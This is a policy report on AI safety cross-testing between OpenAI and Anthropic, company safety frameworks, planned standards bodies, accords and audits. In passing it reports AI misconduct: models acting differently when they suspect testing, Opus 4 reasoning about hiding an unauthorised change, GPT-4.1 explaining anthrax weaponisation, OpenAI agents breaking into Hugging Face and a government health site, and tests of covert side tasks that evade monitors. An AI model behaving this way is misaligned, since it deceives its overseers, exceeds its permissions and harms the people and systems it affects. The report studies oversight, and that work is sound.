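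OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. These scenarios may miss failures specific to the other company's models, making those models look better than they should. OpenAI still found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they suspected they were being tested, so they may have behaved better than usual.

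Automatic grading also produced errors. In one test, a landlord asked for a professional-sounding way to turn away old people, disabled people and families with babies. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge every applicant by the same lawful criteria, and the grader marked that answer as a failure. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

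Making a test fair can also make it less realistic. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. When the message was included, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 on the tutoring test and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. A business deciding whether to build a tutor on GPT-4.1 would care more about that score than the one in the comparison.

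### One result, two winners

The hallucination test is the clearest example of how a scoring rule can determine which company looks safer. OpenAI's models nearly always answered its hard factual questions, while the two Claude models often declined. But on the questions they answered, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

Suppose two models each get 40% of their answers right. Given 100 questions, one refuses 70 and answers 30, getting 12 right and 18 wrong. The other answers all 100, getting 40 right and 60 wrong.

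| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Bold model | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong answers | 18 | 60 | Cautious |
| Number of right answers | 12 | 40 | Bold |
| Share of answers that are right | 40% | 40% | Neither |
| One point for right, minus half for wrong | 3 | 10 | Bold |
| One point for right, minus one for wrong | −6 | −20 | Cautious |

A company could use the first rule and truthfully announce that its cautious model makes up far fewer facts, or use the second and truthfully announce that its bold model answers far more questions correctly. The right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a wrong answer about a prescription can do more harm than one in a pub quiz.

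OpenAI also ran these tests with web search switched off, to see how the models behave when they can't look anything up. With search on, the test is almost trivial for current models, so a customer whose product searches the web would learn little from either company's score. Developers that plan to cross-test should therefore agree on the scoring rule and the permitted tools in advance, or publish the counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals so readers can apply their own rule.

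### What happened after the pilot

Two of the people involved, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, wanted the companies to do more joint testing, according to AI News' *openai and anthropic share models for joint ai safety testing*. But Anthropic said in its report that it expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising. Relations were also strained. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models.

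On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had nevertheless come close to a more formal arrangement, a legally binding contract. They and their lawyers had worked on it early in the year, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The contract would exclude unreleased models, as the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* notes.

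Reports disagree about what happened to the contract. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as continuing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned it for unknown reasons, but relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting. SBS reported more cautiously that a person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that both companies declined to comment. By early December, neither company had announced a signed contract or published a second round of results.

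Musk made a more ambitious proposal at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September. He suggested that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let competitors test their models before release. He compared the current system to marking your own homework, and admitted that testing by rivals would be imperfect but thought it far more likely to reveal problems. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that Musk said the rivals had not agreed. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft praised the idea, but Amodei and Altman preferred to place independent evaluators inside each company. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that the standards body Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were planning would also test models before release.

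### Objections to cross-testing

Ehsan argues that a tester learns its rival's capabilities, safeguards and weak points, and can also collect answers to train a copy of the model. This objection is weak for models already on sale, because a competitor can buy access like anyone else and the proposed contract forbade keeping data. Researchers don't need an agreement to compare public models. Participants in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, working with the developer Thinking Machines Lab, tried more than 300,000 scenarios on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The objection is much stronger for unreleased models, because test results could reveal a rival's next product. Testing them also carries more antitrust risk.

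The two companies might also go easy on each other, because a harsh report this year could bring a harsh one back next year. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other, which would make it harder for smaller companies to compete and wouldn't make anyone safer. The pilot reports don't seem lenient. Anthropic disclosed that GPT-4.1 had explained how to weaponise anthrax, and OpenAI published private reasoning in which Opus 4 planned to avoid admitting an unauthorised change. But readers can't know whether either company ran other tests and left them out.

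Publishing the list of tests before running them would make such omissions visible. With three or more developers, A could test B, B could test C and C could test A, so that no developer would be testing the one that tests it. An outside tester has less to fear from retaliation. Gray Swan, a startup that compares models from several developers, pays for its own public assessments, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

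The pilot's most serious weakness was that it tested models the public was already using, so it couldn't prevent the release of a dangerous one. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, and answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by citing the new model's improvements. Testing after release can still help, because a developer can change a model's instructions or filters and train the next model differently. The contract discussed in 2026 had the same weakness. It would not have covered the unreleased model inside OpenAI that the agents used to attack Hugging Face.

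Testing before release creates its own legal problem. Musk predicted that if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". That would give the company a strong reason to listen to warnings, but also a reason to stay out of cross-testing, since a developer that never receives a warning can't be sued for ignoring it. Ehsan concludes that a voluntary scheme is unstable and that only a rule binding all developers would remove the advantage of staying out. The argument is persuasive for warnings about unreleased models, but less so for tests of public models, which OpenAI and Anthropic carried out without such a rule.

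### Sharing the tests instead

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by sharing their tests instead of their models. During the pilot, Anthropic was also working to release three of its tools to other developers and outside testers: the materials for its blackmail scenarios, its automated auditing agent, and SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Bowman and colleagues thought open release could reach more developers than closely coordinated exercises.

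Developers use tests that others have built. OpenAI based its jailbreak test on StrongREJECT, a published benchmark, and asked 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Microsoft also used OpenAI's test text to score MAI-2, though that test doesn't measure safety. OpenAI found the pilot's tests fairly easy to run, but thought more standard tools would make the next round easier. Such tools might also have prevented the errors that OpenAI's models made with Anthropic's plain-text commands.

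A shared test lets a developer examine an unreleased model without showing it to a competitor. But the developer is then evaluating its own model, and it can train the model on questions it has already seen. A rival could give a secret set of questions to an independent evaluator, who would run them on the unreleased model and report the results only to the model's developer until release. The rival would learn nothing about the model before release, and the developer wouldn't see the questions in advance.

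## Turning recommendations into company policy, standards and law

A recommended practice has an effect only once a developer adopts it or a government requires it. An outside evaluator proposed safety frameworks in 2023, a dozen companies had written one by 2025, and California then required its largest developers to have one.

### How safety frameworks spread

METR, the non-profit evaluator, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. Four more companies signed later.

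METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Six came from the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and six from Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia. At least eight of the 20 companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework therefore hadn't done so. The FMF had also counted twelve in April, so the total hadn't risen in eight months. It has probably risen since, because California's requirement took effect in January 2026.

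### Whether the FMF led or followed

METR checked each framework for nine elements. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and how the company will update the policy. The table shows METR's results for the other six elements, with FMF members and non-members listed separately.

| Element | FMF members (of 6) | Others (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
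| Protecting the model from theft | 6 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting release | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 6 | 1 |
| When and how often to test | 6 | 3 |

The members' frameworks are clearly more alike, as one would expect if the FMF's papers had shaped them. The timing also fits at first glance, since Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, three months after the FMF's brief on what a framework should contain.

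But the Seoul signatories had promised to publish by a summit in Paris that month, and several companies outside the FMF published at about the same time. The main elements are also older than the brief. In August 2024, METR found capability thresholds, conditions for halting and plans for testing in the three frameworks it examined. And G42, an Emirati company outside the FMF, has all nine elements, while Amazon, a member, has eight. Company size may explain the differences in the table better than membership does, since the FMF's members include the companies that wrote the first frameworks and have the most staff to write long ones.

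A better test would take something the FMF recommended before any member did it, and check which developers added it to later versions of their frameworks. In June 2025, for example, the FMF separated the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous from the threshold at which its safeguards are good enough. If four members adopted that distinction in their next revision and no other developers did, the FMF's paper probably influenced them, but if members and non-members adopted it at the same time, a new law would be a more likely cause. Anyone could run this test because the frameworks are public.

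Meta's framework suggests that the FMF's influence is limited. In June 2025 the FMF reported an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover autonomous behaviour, but six months later Meta's still covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Companies had begun to converge on the main elements of their frameworks without the FMF, which mostly recorded what they had in common. That record is still useful to companies writing their first framework and to legislators deciding what to require.

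### How capability thresholds became law

In 2023, companies set their own capability thresholds voluntarily. European and Californian rules now require companies to set thresholds, but don't specify what they should be.

| | FMF papers | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who needs thresholds** | Nobody, though the FMF recommends them | Companies that sign the code | Large frontier developers |
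| **What kind** | Capability thresholds, for now | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one not yet reached | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| **Who sets the level** | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| **On breach** | Nothing | The European Commission can act under the AI Act | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

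The EU code spells out how companies can meet their binding duties under the AI Act. A company can decline to sign the code, but it then has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code also goes beyond what companies had promised by requiring them to define at least one risk tier that their models haven't reached. If a developer has three tiers and its newest model reaches the third, it has to define a fourth, so that there is always a higher tier to warn of greater risk as its models improve.

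Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so breaking its own promises now breaks the law. This gives the promises more force, but it also makes vague ones legally safer for the developer. Suppose developer A promises to retest its model after every doubling in capability, and developer B promises to retest "as appropriate". If both skip a test, the state has a simple case against A and hardly any case against B. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

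How much this matters depends on how California applies SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the power to check what they report. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. If officials accept the phrase "as appropriate", other states may too, since New York and Illinois have already adopted similar schemes.

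The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties". The government hasn't published a draft law or a starting date, or defined which companies the rules would cover.

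*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in September 2026, about 20 countries also proposed that UN members explore an international institution that would, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* describes the countries' statement as a call for binding oversight to replace corporate self-regulation, but the countries proposed only that members explore such an institution. States would first have to agree on which thresholds to use, since the FMF's members alone have six different cyber thresholds.

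Technical standards could supply that common measure. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares company frameworks with international risk management standards. It finds that the frameworks often leave out how the company defines risk, why it chose a threshold, and what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a framework might set its danger threshold at 80% on a biology test without explaining why it chose 80% rather than 60%. The international standards require such explanations, but they weren't written for frontier AI and are slow to change.

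### Three attempts to go beyond papers

In the autumn of 2026, developers made or planned three joint commitments that go beyond recommending a practice.

| | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Planned | Signed 29 September | Signed 9 November |
| **Companies** | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and five others |
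| **Governments** | None | President Trump | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| **Main promise** | Common standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Shared evaluation methods, public results and early warnings |
| **On breach** | Undecided | No penalty | No penalty |

Amazon, an FMF member, signed neither the accord nor the Paris call.

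### The standards body

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI has not launched. The Information reported on 24 September that its founders hoped to open it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they had not announced a launch.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something like a joint AI safety organization in July, and OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. The companies first wanted federal oversight. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

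The planned body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, decide what the companies' existing safety promises require in practice, and accredit auditors. The working group hasn't decided whether it should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but members of the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis wrote that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry. The FMF's revenue of $3 million a year would be far too little.

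The founders of the planned AI standards authority are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers. Federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't stay in business. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the AI authority would have neither compulsory membership nor a government overseer, and that its founders haven't set out its enforcement powers.

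Without legal backing, the body's strongest sanction would probably be to expel a member or refuse to certify its models. In a prisoner's dilemma, that works only if a developer would lose more from expulsion than it would gain by skipping a safeguard. Certification might be valuable enough if governments bought only certified models or insurers charged less to cover them. If customers ignored it, a company could leave with little to lose as soon as the rules became expensive to follow.

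The founders are considering people who could make the body more credible, including Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises the government's testing centre. Neither appointment is certain, and the founders hadn't yet contacted everyone on their list. 李 also cites someone who had worked with the FMF and doubted the whole approach, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

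### The White House accord

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* puts the accord's length at 308 words. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, have an internal team check those controls, and have an independent outsider assess them. A board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

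The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, although Trump compared it to a constitution. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord also leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. One company's auditor might spend six months with an unreleased model while another's reads the company's paperwork, and both companies could announce that they had passed an audit. The planned Standards Authority could fix this by accrediting auditors, but two of the six signers, Meta and Nvidia, oppose that kind of coordination.

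At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signers agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that January date. With a deadline set, outsiders can at least check whether each company has named an auditor on time, which they couldn't do in September.

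A company that breaks the accord could still face legal action under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue businesses that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that publicly claimed to have controls it lacked. The FTC disclosed on 30 September that it was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. AI Central reports that the investigation concerns how they disclosed and contained incidents involving their AI agents.

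### The Paris call

The Paris call has a broader list of signers. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), using a list from the Canadian prime minister's office, names six national leaders, ten companies and four civil society groups. Five of the companies are smaller or more specialised: Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Japan's and Britain's prime ministers took part in the meeting, but neither country is on the list.

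The signers promise more than the White House accord requires. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of their commitments. Developers agreed to disclose their models' known abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Results that aren't sensitive will go into a shared public repository in a standard format. Governments agreed to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

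The repository would be the most useful of these, because system cards are hard to compare. But the French government's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

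### Do voluntary papers prepare binding rules or delay them?

When seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* welcomed the commitments and expressed hope that they would lead to binding ones. Safety frameworks support that hope. Legislators in 2023 would have struggled to define a capability threshold, let alone require one, but by 2025 California had a dozen examples to choose from. A voluntary period also gives everyone time to find out which methods are bad before rules can lock them in.

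Sceptics reply that companies often make promises to avoid rules, and the accord is their best example. Zuckerberg circulated the draft after discussing regulation with the Speaker of the House, and Huang helped gather support, according to Semafor reporting summarised in ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). Opposition from the same two executives had helped stall the order for a joint regulator. When Trump announced the accord, he praised the companies' "self-policing" and rejected new federal rules. More than three years after the 2023 commitments, Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI safety.

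The accord's supporters can point to its last lines, which allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Two of the six signers, Anthropic and OpenAI, want more than that, and their leaders again called for tighter rules on 30 November (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). The companies therefore signed with different hopes for the accord, which some may see as a first draft of a law and others as a substitute for one.

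The record suggests that voluntary papers influence what a law contains much more than whether it passes. Where legislators already wanted to act, as in California, the frameworks gave them something to require. In Australia, an incident prompted the government to act. It announced its plan on the same day that it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website, but its list of requirements still includes published safety frameworks. In Washington, where the president opposes new rules, the accord gave him something to offer instead. It probably delayed federal action a little, though the joint regulator had stalled before anyone signed it.

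### Do the largest developers' rules protect the public or their position?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. AI Central makes a more detailed version of the charge, arguing that the accord's four layers describe departments that the largest developers already have. If Congress turned the layers into law, AI Central says, the signers would comply immediately, while smaller companies would have to build everything from scratch.

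Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that an internal team, an auditor and the paperwork cost $10 million a year. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and one with revenue of $100 million would spend 10%. But a legislature can exempt small companies. SB 53's framework requirement covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which the same $10 million would be less than 2%. Such an exemption answers most of this objection, as long as a small company can't build a model as dangerous as a large one's.

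The facts also count against the theory that the whole safety campaign is a plot to keep competitors out. AI Central itself observes that the accord asks for less than several signers had publicly demanded. The accord is 308 words long and contains no penalty, and a cartel trying to shut out competitors would probably have wanted stricter terms. The large companies disagree with one another, too. Meta favours leaving each company responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

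The more modest worry, that companies will write rules describing what they already do, seems well founded. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the signers were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to. Before SB 53 took effect, FMF members likewise had almost every element that METR looked for. Such a rule can still stop a company from dropping a precaution when competition gets fiercer. One way to judge whom a rule serves is to ask what whoever wrote it will have to do differently. Under the Paris call they will have to publish comparable results, while under the accord they may have to do little more than hire an auditor.

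Governments can't easily do without the developers' help, because few people understand the technology well enough to write about it. Of those who worked on Carnegie's study of SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California Office of Emergency Services. These moves, which the study's author page discloses, don't make it unreliable, but they show how small the pool of experts is. Paying for public testers who could work for neither side would do more to balance that pool than keeping the companies out of the discussion.

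### Developers outside the room

Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, but METR found no published framework from any Chinese developer in December 2025. No Chinese company signed the accord or the Paris call, and neither the Chinese nor the American government signed the Paris call, as BetaKit reported. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump made clear afterwards that he wanted little more cooperation than that, because he thought the United States was ahead.

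The Standards Authority's founders don't expect their first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its standards could cover these developers later if their models become capable enough. Some critics fear that the developers will then have to meet standards they had no part in writing. The Paris call was more open to them, since Mistral publishes many of its models and Hugging Face hosts other people's.

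Some of the promises don't suit open models, however. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but not the copies people have downloaded, so the Paris signers' promise to build in a way of shutting models down means much less for open developers. Users can also strip a downloaded copy of the filters that block dangerous requests. If developers with closed models write the standards alone, they may well require safeguards that open developers can't provide and say too little about those they can, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

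Laws can bind companies that are outside the industry's voluntary groups. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers its models in Europe, wherever it is based, so a Chinese company with European customers has duties there even though it has signed no voluntary agreement. The Act is harder to enforce when the company has no European office and has already released the model for anyone to copy. Testing before release matters most for these developers, who have the least say in what the tests will be.

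## Checking whether developers do what the papers say

Anyone can confirm that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published a paper, but it is much harder to find out whether the paper made AI safer. A company may ignore the advice, break a promise to follow it, or follow it and find that it doesn't help.

### Four levels of evidence

People often run four separate claims together. The table uses outside testing of models as an example.

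| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A paper exists | The paper | The FMF published a report on outside testing in August 2025 |
| A developer endorses it | A promise in the company's own name, definite enough to break | A safety framework commits the company to outside tests before every release |
| Practice changes | Records from before and after, preferably from an outsider | Testers who used to get a model for one week now get it for four |
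| Risk falls | Less harm than there would otherwise have been | Testers find a fault that attackers would have used, and the developer fixes it |

The Frontier Model Forum's list of publications supports only the claim in the top row. A developer's membership in the Forum adds little evidence, because the Forum doesn't disclose whether every member approves every paper.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up models at other times. This is better evidence of practice than a policy that gives the committee this power, because it shows that the committee used it. But the public has few details of when or why, so outsiders can't judge whether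 the delays made the models safer.

Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure a fall in catastrophic risk by counting them. Suppose a developer's models have a 2% chance of causing one each year, and a new safeguard cuts that to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe rises from about 82% to 90%. Ten years without one is likely either way, so it would be almost no evidence that the safeguard worked. Researchers have to count more frequent events instead, such as successful jailbreaks or agents that escape their test environments.

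### What three audits found

Three large audits have scored developers on their safety promises and practices. All of them rely mainly on what the companies publish.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments that companies began making in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored 16 companies, using only what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%.

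The six FMF members took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but all six had also signed in the first round, and they include some of the richest companies in the world. Inflection, the only other company to sign that early, scored 37%, but one small company isn't enough to separate the effect of membership from the effects of size and early interest.

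Four indicators covered the sharing of information:

| Indicator | Companies that met it (of 16) | What earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of a US government consortium |
| Sharing with other companies | 9 | Sharing beyond what the company makes public |
| Joining a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | Mostly membership of the FMF |
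| Sharing with government | 2 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |

Every company met the easiest indicator by joining the same consortium, which was enough even if it shared nothing with the other members. The FMF's members got their point for having a forum that shares risks. They had practised with public material by then, but did not announce their information-sharing agreement until three months later. Wang and colleagues were stricter about Meta's claim that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models. They gave no credit for this because the promise went beyond public disclosure.

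The audit gave full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images to companies that make neither, which helped make that the best-kept commitment, at 92%. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. Palantir's score, which is 0% in one place and 100% in the other, would account for the difference.

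Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set a much higher standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They judged twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, so lack of knowledge explains only part of the shortfall. The gap between the typical framework (20%) and the best available provisions (75%) was widest in how companies run their risk management. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, although banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades.

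SaferAI, the non-profit behind this audit, helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning for each score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators cover test results, past incidents and whistleblower protection, among other things, as well as promises. On a scale with a maximum of 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66 and Mistral came last with 0.33. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't reconstruct a company's score. Some indicators also measure something other than safety, such as whether the company answered the Institute's own survey or backed a public call to prohibit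 the development of superintelligence for now.

The six FMF members did as follows:

| Member | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |

The scores in the White House column and the next one differ mainly because the audits used different standards, since the companies didn't change that much between them. The White House audit checked whether a company had published enough to satisfy a short and often vague promise, while the other compared its policy with good practice in dangerous industries. A reader who saw only the first column might conclude that these companies keep about three-quarters of their promises, and one who saw only the second that they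 do about a quarter of what they should.

The rankings are more useful than the percentages. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three audits, which is decent evidence that they document their safety work better than their rivals do. However, the audits draw on many of the same documents, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The order below the top two depends on what the auditor counts. Meta scores slightly higher than Google on frameworks because it describes its threat scenarios more explicitly, but much lower in the index, which also covers research and testing.

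### How a score can measure disclosure

Suppose company A takes nine of ten sensible precautions but publishes only four of them, while company B takes six and publishes all six. An auditor who relies on public documents would score A at 40% and B at 60%, even though A is more careful. Publishing the other five would raise A's score to 90% without making anyone safer.

A framework audit can also overstate what a company does, because it gives credit for a promise whether or not the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though its framework committed it to sharing test results.

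Companies sometimes have good reasons to say little. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Lawyers may also advise against detailed promises, which can create legal liability if the company breaks them. Wang and colleagues accept the security concern but note that, for every indicator of weight security, at least one company had found something it could safely publish.

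*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the other two left out. If one developer can publish a detail safely, its rivals can usually publish the equivalent.

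Disclosure is still worth scoring, because other developers can't respond to a safeguard they don't know about. But an audit would be less misleading if it scored what the company had published separately from what an outsider had confirmed. In the example, A would then have a reason to let an outsider check the precautions it prefers not to describe.

### Auditing one FMF paper

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) shows what happens when someone tries to check members against the FMF's own advice. The report describes three uses for outside assessors: to confirm the developer's tests, to examine the model with methods of their own, and to supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum presents all this as a description of current practice and sets no standards. The report does recommend approaches, though, and three pieces of its advice are definite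 enough to try out:

- Outsiders should test a version of the model that represents the one people will use.
- Outsiders should confirm the developer's own results, by repeating important tests or reviewing their design.
- Reviewers should have sufficient time. The FMF gives this advice about reviews of a developer's whole safety argument, but it applies just as well to tests.

In the table, "met" means public documents describe the practice for a recent leading model. "Partly met" means the practice is limited or the company promises it only at its own discretion. "Not met" means outside reviewers looked for the practice and found neither it nor a firm promise of it. The verdicts draw on the companies' statements and the three audits' findings from frameworks and system cards.

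| Member | Tests a representative model | Confirms the developer's results | Has sufficient time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Anthropic | Met | Partly met | Cannot tell |
| Google | Met | Not met | Cannot tell |
| Meta | Partly met | Not met | Cannot tell |
| Microsoft | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI | Met | Partly met | Cannot tell |

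Outside testing is well established at three of the members. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors received early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch, and Google's documents on its Gemini 3 models describe outside tests for weapons and hacking risks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Meta with more outside evaluations than before but rated its risk assessment slightly below the leaders'. They didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon. Wang and colleagues found no published evidence that either company used outside red-teamers by the end of 2024, but they reported this before the FMF's report came out.

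Outside confirmation is rarer. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting outsiders repeat their tests, the highest scores of the twelve companies, but noted that both companies still made the decision themselves. The Institute's reviewers found no formal audit at Google and told Meta to create a way to audit its framework. One reviewer found no independent audit at Anthropic either, so Anthropic's "partly met" rating is based on what its framework provides for.

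The last column is the most revealing because some of the numbers are public. miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had two weeks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the FMF never specified how long is sufficient, so there is no standard to judge these times against. If it had recommended two weeks, only METR's evaluation would have met the standard.

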